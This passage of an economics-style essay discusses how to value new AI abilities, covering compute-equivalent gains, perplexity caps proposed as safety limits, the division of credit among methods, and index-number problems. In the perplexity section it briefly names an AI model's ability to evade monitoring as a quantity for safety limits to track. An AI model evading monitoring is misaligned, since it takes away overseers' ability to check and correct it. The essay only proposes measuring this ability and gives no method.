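A company that sells both kinds of model could replace most of these guesses with measurements. It could offer randomly chosen customers different discounts for going without reasoning models for a month, and see who accepts. The discounts they accept would give W, and their bills would give E. The company could then run the older model on a sample of their earlier tasks to see which ones it fails and how many attempts it needs for the others.

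## Where the analogy fails

Forecasters would have little use for M, the factor by which buyers would have to raise their spending to do without a new ability, even if a company ran that experiment and measured it. Better data also wouldn't settle whose spending should count or which method deserves the credit.

### Prediction and value

Forecasters use effective compute to predict what a laboratory can achieve with a given budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that imply about 15 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each tenfold rise in effective compute, whether the rise comes from better methods or from more computing power. If a new method triples efficiency, a forecaster can expect about 7 more points from the same compute. A forecaster can't make such a prediction from an M of 1.1, because it means that buyers would need 10 percent more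 money to do without the ability, which could be true whether the technical change was small or huge.

The paper also separates abilities that help with AI research from abilities that raise economic output. Most buyers' spending reflects the economic abilities, but the research abilities determine whether AI will speed up its own development.

The best reply is to treat the laboratory as the buyer. A laboratory spends money on staff, experiments and AI models to make research progress. Its M for a new ability would be the factor by which it would have to raise that budget to progress as fast without the ability. This is close to how much research effort grows when models improve, a quantity the paper needs but finds very hard to measure. By the paper's rough calculation, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.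 The paper estimates that the actual figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents arrived.

Measures designed for prediction can also miss new abilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that developers use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to go below certain perplexity levels until they were better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss discussed earlier.

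Perplexity falls as compute grows, so an improvement in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, usually has a finite compute equivalent. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code held out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

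Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan's data show almost the same loss for GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, but overall capability scores of 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, a later reasoning model, but scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

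Reasoning training has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1 when measured by loss, but the result is different when measured by capability scores. If those scores use the same scale as the ECI, adding the 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 would take about 11 times the training compute, which is close to the tenfold gain that Gundlach and colleagues cited. Still, neither figure shows that a larger GPT-4o could solve the problems that o1 solves, since a model can gain points on a combined score in many ways.

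Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. It also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue if perplexity were capped. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ECI scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores (95 percent interval: 35 to 75 percent). If leading laboratories' models behave the same way, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

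Perplexity can also be infinite for trivial reasons. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text with a Z in it, so its perplexity on that text is infinite. They still support a cap as one part of a wider set of limits.

M would not fill the gaps in a perplexity limit, because a safety limit has to cover everything a model can do, including things hardly anyone would pay for. Kaplan suggests tracking three quantities alongside loss: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

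### Whose demand counts

The insurance company pays $1,000 a month for assessments of photographs and gains another $1,000 in surplus. If each $1 assessment costs the developer 40 cents to supply, the developer makes $600 a month, and this is the figure it would consider when deciding whether to work on the method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI firms' revenue is probably only a small share of the value they create, so a developer's earnings are a poor guide to what an ability is worth to everyone else.

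A model may also harm people who neither sell nor buy it. One that can assess a damaged car might also be able to identify a stranger in a photograph. Suppose 500 people would each need $5 a month to be as well off as they were before strangers could identify them this way. Their combined loss is $2,500 a month, more than the developer and the insurance company gain together. The company's M is still 1.1, and sales data do not record the loss because the people harmed bought nothing.

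Economists have a way to include such losses. Trammell describes valuing a change in the weather by asking people how much they would pay for the improvement, or how much they would accept to undo it. The two answers are the same for a small change but can be very far apart for a large harm, as they were for the household that would pay at most $80 for beef but would accept no amount to go without it. If a new ability made it easy to build a biological weapon, people's wealth would limit what they could pay to prevent it, but there might be no payment that would persuade them to accept it. Choosing between the two figures means deciding whether people have a right to be free of the risk, a question price theory doesn't answer.

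Even among buyers, the average depends on the weights. The insurance company spends $10,000 a month on AI and has an M of 1.1. If the translation agency, with an M of 1, spends $1,000 a month, the average M is 1.09 when weighted by spending and 1.05 when weighted equally. Weighting by spending suits a question about the whole market, while equal weighting suits a question about the typical customer.

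### Dividing the credit

A method rarely produces an ability on its own. Reading photographs takes a suitable network, millions of pictures and enough compute to learn from them. Suppose the ability is worth $1,000 a month and disappears if any of the three is missing. The usual test values each one by what would be lost without it, so each is worth $1,000 a month and the three values add up to $3,000.

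Even finite efficiency gains are hard to divide between methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers two necessary processes whose compute requirements add. Suppose each process takes 50 units of compute, for a total of 100. One method cuts the first process's compute to a tenth, which lowers the total to 55, a 1.82-fold gain. Another method then does the same for the second process and lowers the total to 10, a 5.5-fold gain. If the methods had arrived in the opposite order, they would have swapped gains, but the combined gain would still have been tenfold.

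Hernandez and Brown met this difficulty when they tried to explain their 44-fold saving. They cite an earlier comparison in which batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, gave a 14-fold saving. They also credit a 4.3-fold saving to sparser connections between the parts of a network, 1.8-fold to an automated search for better designs, and 2.1-fold to choosing a more suitable size. These four figures multiply to about 230, far more than 44, though they come from different networks and levels of accuracy. Hernandez and Brown warn that such gains may combine in unpredictable ways. When they tried to train ShuffleNet, one of the newer networks, without batch normalization, it learned nothing. Batch normalization therefore gave a 14-fold saving in one network and looked indispensable in another, although they suspected that ShuffleNet would have learned without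 it if its starting values had been chosen more carefully.

Separating methods from data is no easier. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that learned partly by imitating a larger one, BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities while using 3 percent of BERT's training compute. We could credit the imitation technique, the data it provides, or the compute used to train BERT, since DistilBERT would have had nothing to imitate without it.

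A standard way to share out a joint gain, proposed by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953, is to average the gain each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. The network design, the captioned photographs and the compute would then get $333 each. But the result depends on how we count contributors. If the photographs and their captions count separately, and the model needs both, each of the four contributors gets $250, and the data's share rises from a third to half.

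For many purposes, nobody has to divide the credit among methods. M measures the value of the ability, which is why the calculation began by naming the good instead of the method. A laboratory deciding whether to keep one technique secret can ask what rivals would lack without it, given everything else they already have. That question has a definite answer, which misleads only if someone adds it to the answers for other techniques or treats it as the technique's value in all circumstances.

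### The order in which goods arrive

The ordinary new-goods gap arises when a product goes on sale, while Trammell's "deep issue" concerns what happens to an index afterwards. Statisticians usually measure real consumption by averaging the growth rates of all goods over short periods, weighting each good by its share of spending, and chaining the results together.

In Trammell's example, an economy at first produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once performances are common, their number grows by 1 percent a year. People can get only so much well-being from food, and only so much from music. As food becomes plentiful, an extra apple is worth less and less, and people spend more of their budget on quartets. The quartets' share of spending approaches 100 percent, so measured growth falls from 5 percent a year toward 1 percent, even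 though people have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and have the music too.

If the quartets later disappear, measured consumption falls further. People then have as much food as if nobody had invented quartets, but the index is lower than it would have been in that case. The index therefore depends on the path the economy took as well as on where it ended up.

This can't happen if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning that a richer person facing the same prices buys proportionally more of everything. Everyone then spends the same share of their budget on each good, and the chained index follows well-being exactly. Real preferences aren't homothetic, since a hungry person spends a much larger share on food than a billionaire.

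A perfect survey of what people would have paid for the first quartets would close the ordinary new-goods gap but would not solve this problem. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) illustrates the difference with an example in which the new good goes on sale at exactly its reservation price. Nobody buys any at first, so there is no missing surplus. Both goods then become easier to produce for 14 years, after which only the old good continues to become easier to produce.

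| Period | Measured growth a year with the new good | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 2% | 2% |
| First 14 years | 30% | 30% |
| Afterwards | 1.5% | 100% |

People are much better off with the new good. Growth looks slow in the last period because the old good, whose quantity doubles every year, accounts for only 1/67 of spending. Jess Riedel commented on the post that this result comes from the shape of people's preferences and has little to do with novelty. The same slowdown would occur if the second good had always been available and people had only later become rich enough to want it.

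An index of AI output could behave the same way. If text became almost free and buyers moved most of their spending to a new ability that improved slowly, measured growth might fall even though the new ability benefited every buyer.

CES preferences are homothetic, so M avoids the problem as long as all buyers share them. If the earlier buyer with a σ of 2 ends up spending 30 percent of the budget on each of two new abilities, whichever arrives first has an M of 1.75 and the second has an M of 1.43. The product is 2.5 in either order, so the order changes how much credit each ability gets but not the total.

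When preferences aren't homothetic, we can avoid chaining by comparing the two dates directly. The expenditure function depends only on prices and the chosen level of well-being, so the path of prices between the dates doesn't matter. If quartets appear and then disappear, and food ends up at its original price, the ratio is exactly 1. But the choice of level now matters, because someone with both food and music may be better off than any amount of food alone could make them. The value of quartets is infinite when measured at that level, but finite at the level people had reached before the invention. The compute-equivalent gain g and the compute saving h differ in the same way.

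### Implausible pasts

A small yearly correction can compound into a very large one over centuries. In 1996 the economist William Nordhaus studied the price of light and found that conventional price indices had missed most of its fall. He then extended the result to other goods, using rough guesses of the errors in their prices. By conventional measures, American real wages grew 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. Nordhaus's corrections raised this to 40-fold in his cautious case and 190-fold in his less cautious one.

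Charles Hulten, another economist, asked what such corrections implied about the past. Suppose a worker earned $30,000 in 1992. If real wages had grown 13-fold since 1800, the 1800 wage would be about $2,300 at 1992 prices. If they had grown 190-fold, it would be $158 a year, or 43 cents a day for food, rent and everything else. The 190-fold figure adds about 1.4 percentage points a year to wage growth. If we apply that correction back to 1569 and assume no other growth before 1800, the wage falls to about $6 a year. Yet Pieter Bruegel the Elder, who died that year, painted peasants feasting and dancing. Robert Gordon, Bresnahan's co-editor, later named the problem after Hulten and Bruegel.

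One reply is that the error wasn't constant. Fewer new products appeared before industrialisation, so the correction for those centuries should be smaller.

A second reply is that dividing every income by the same factor assumes homothetic preferences, so that rich and poor households gain equally from new goods. A worker in 1800 who spent almost everything on food, fuel and rent would have spent very little on new products. With a σ of 2 and a 2 percent share of spending, those products would have had an M of only 1.02. Workers in 1800 weren't necessarily starving just because a worker in 1992 might have needed a huge income to live equally well on the goods of 1800.

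Anson Ho of Epoch AI has a similar doubt about AI. His best guess is that better software, including better data, cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at the tenfold rate they would differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million. Ho calls this "crazy", because the two models' algorithms don't look that different. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold yearly rate, which would still give a factor of about 47,000 over six years. Some trend lines with only a few data points imply 30,000-fold or even 240-million-fold progress in a single year, and Ho treats those as outliers.

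The level of performance may explain part of the puzzle, as the level of well-being did for wages. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This is far less than a million-fold, though it covers only pretraining. Ho's own explanations are that much of the gain came from better data and that some methods help more at larger scale. If they do, GPT-2's methods could need a million times the compute to match DeepSeek-V3, even though newer methods save much less than that at GPT-2's level.

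AI researchers can check such claims because they can still run old models such as GPT-2, whereas economic historians can't give a household access to the shops of 1800. If yearly estimates of M multiplied to 50 over a decade, a researcher could ask buyers whether they would rather have $200 to spend on today's models or $9,000 to spend on the old ones. If most chose the old models, the chained figure would be too high.

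### Reporting the whole curve

When a comparison gives an astronomical number, Hernandez and Brown recommend plotting performance against training compute and studying the whole graph. In the earlier example with ceilings of 70 and 100, the graph would show the newer method's advantage at small budgets and the performance level the older method can't exceed. We could work out g and h at any budget from the same two curves.

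A graph also shows whether a method improves on an older one throughout or only beyond a certain point. On Hernandez and Brown's graph, GoogLeNet is more accurate than AlexNet at every amount of compute, so its efficiency gain is above 1 at every accuracy level that both reach. VGG-11's advantage begins only where AlexNet's curve ends. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory that tested the design only at the smaller scale might reasonably drop it.

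Drawing a separate curve for each kind of task helps show a new ability. The text-only model's score on identifying who is wearing a hat would stay at 25 percent however much compute it had, while the newer model's score would rise. Readers would see the new ability without anyone having to calculate an infinite ratio. In a combined score, the same ability might look like an ordinary gain of a few points.

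The main obstacle is a lack of data, because training models at many scales is expensive and companies keep most of the results private. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are plotted against time, not compute, so they don't separate better methods from larger training runs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ operations, but an upper limit isn't enough to draw a curve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that results on how reinforcement learning scales are mostly unpublished. Curves are also limited to the range that researchers have tested, and over that range the two possible LSTM curves, with floors of 1.9 and 3.0, were almost identical.

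For comparing two methods on one task, I expect the curves to be more useful than any single multiple, because they show how the advantage changes with scale. But a funder choosing between better image reading and better mathematical reasoning would still have to decide how much each is worth. The two graphs would have different vertical axes, and ten points on one test might be worth far more than ten on the other. The funder would need evidence beyond the graphs, such as what buyers would pay for each ability.
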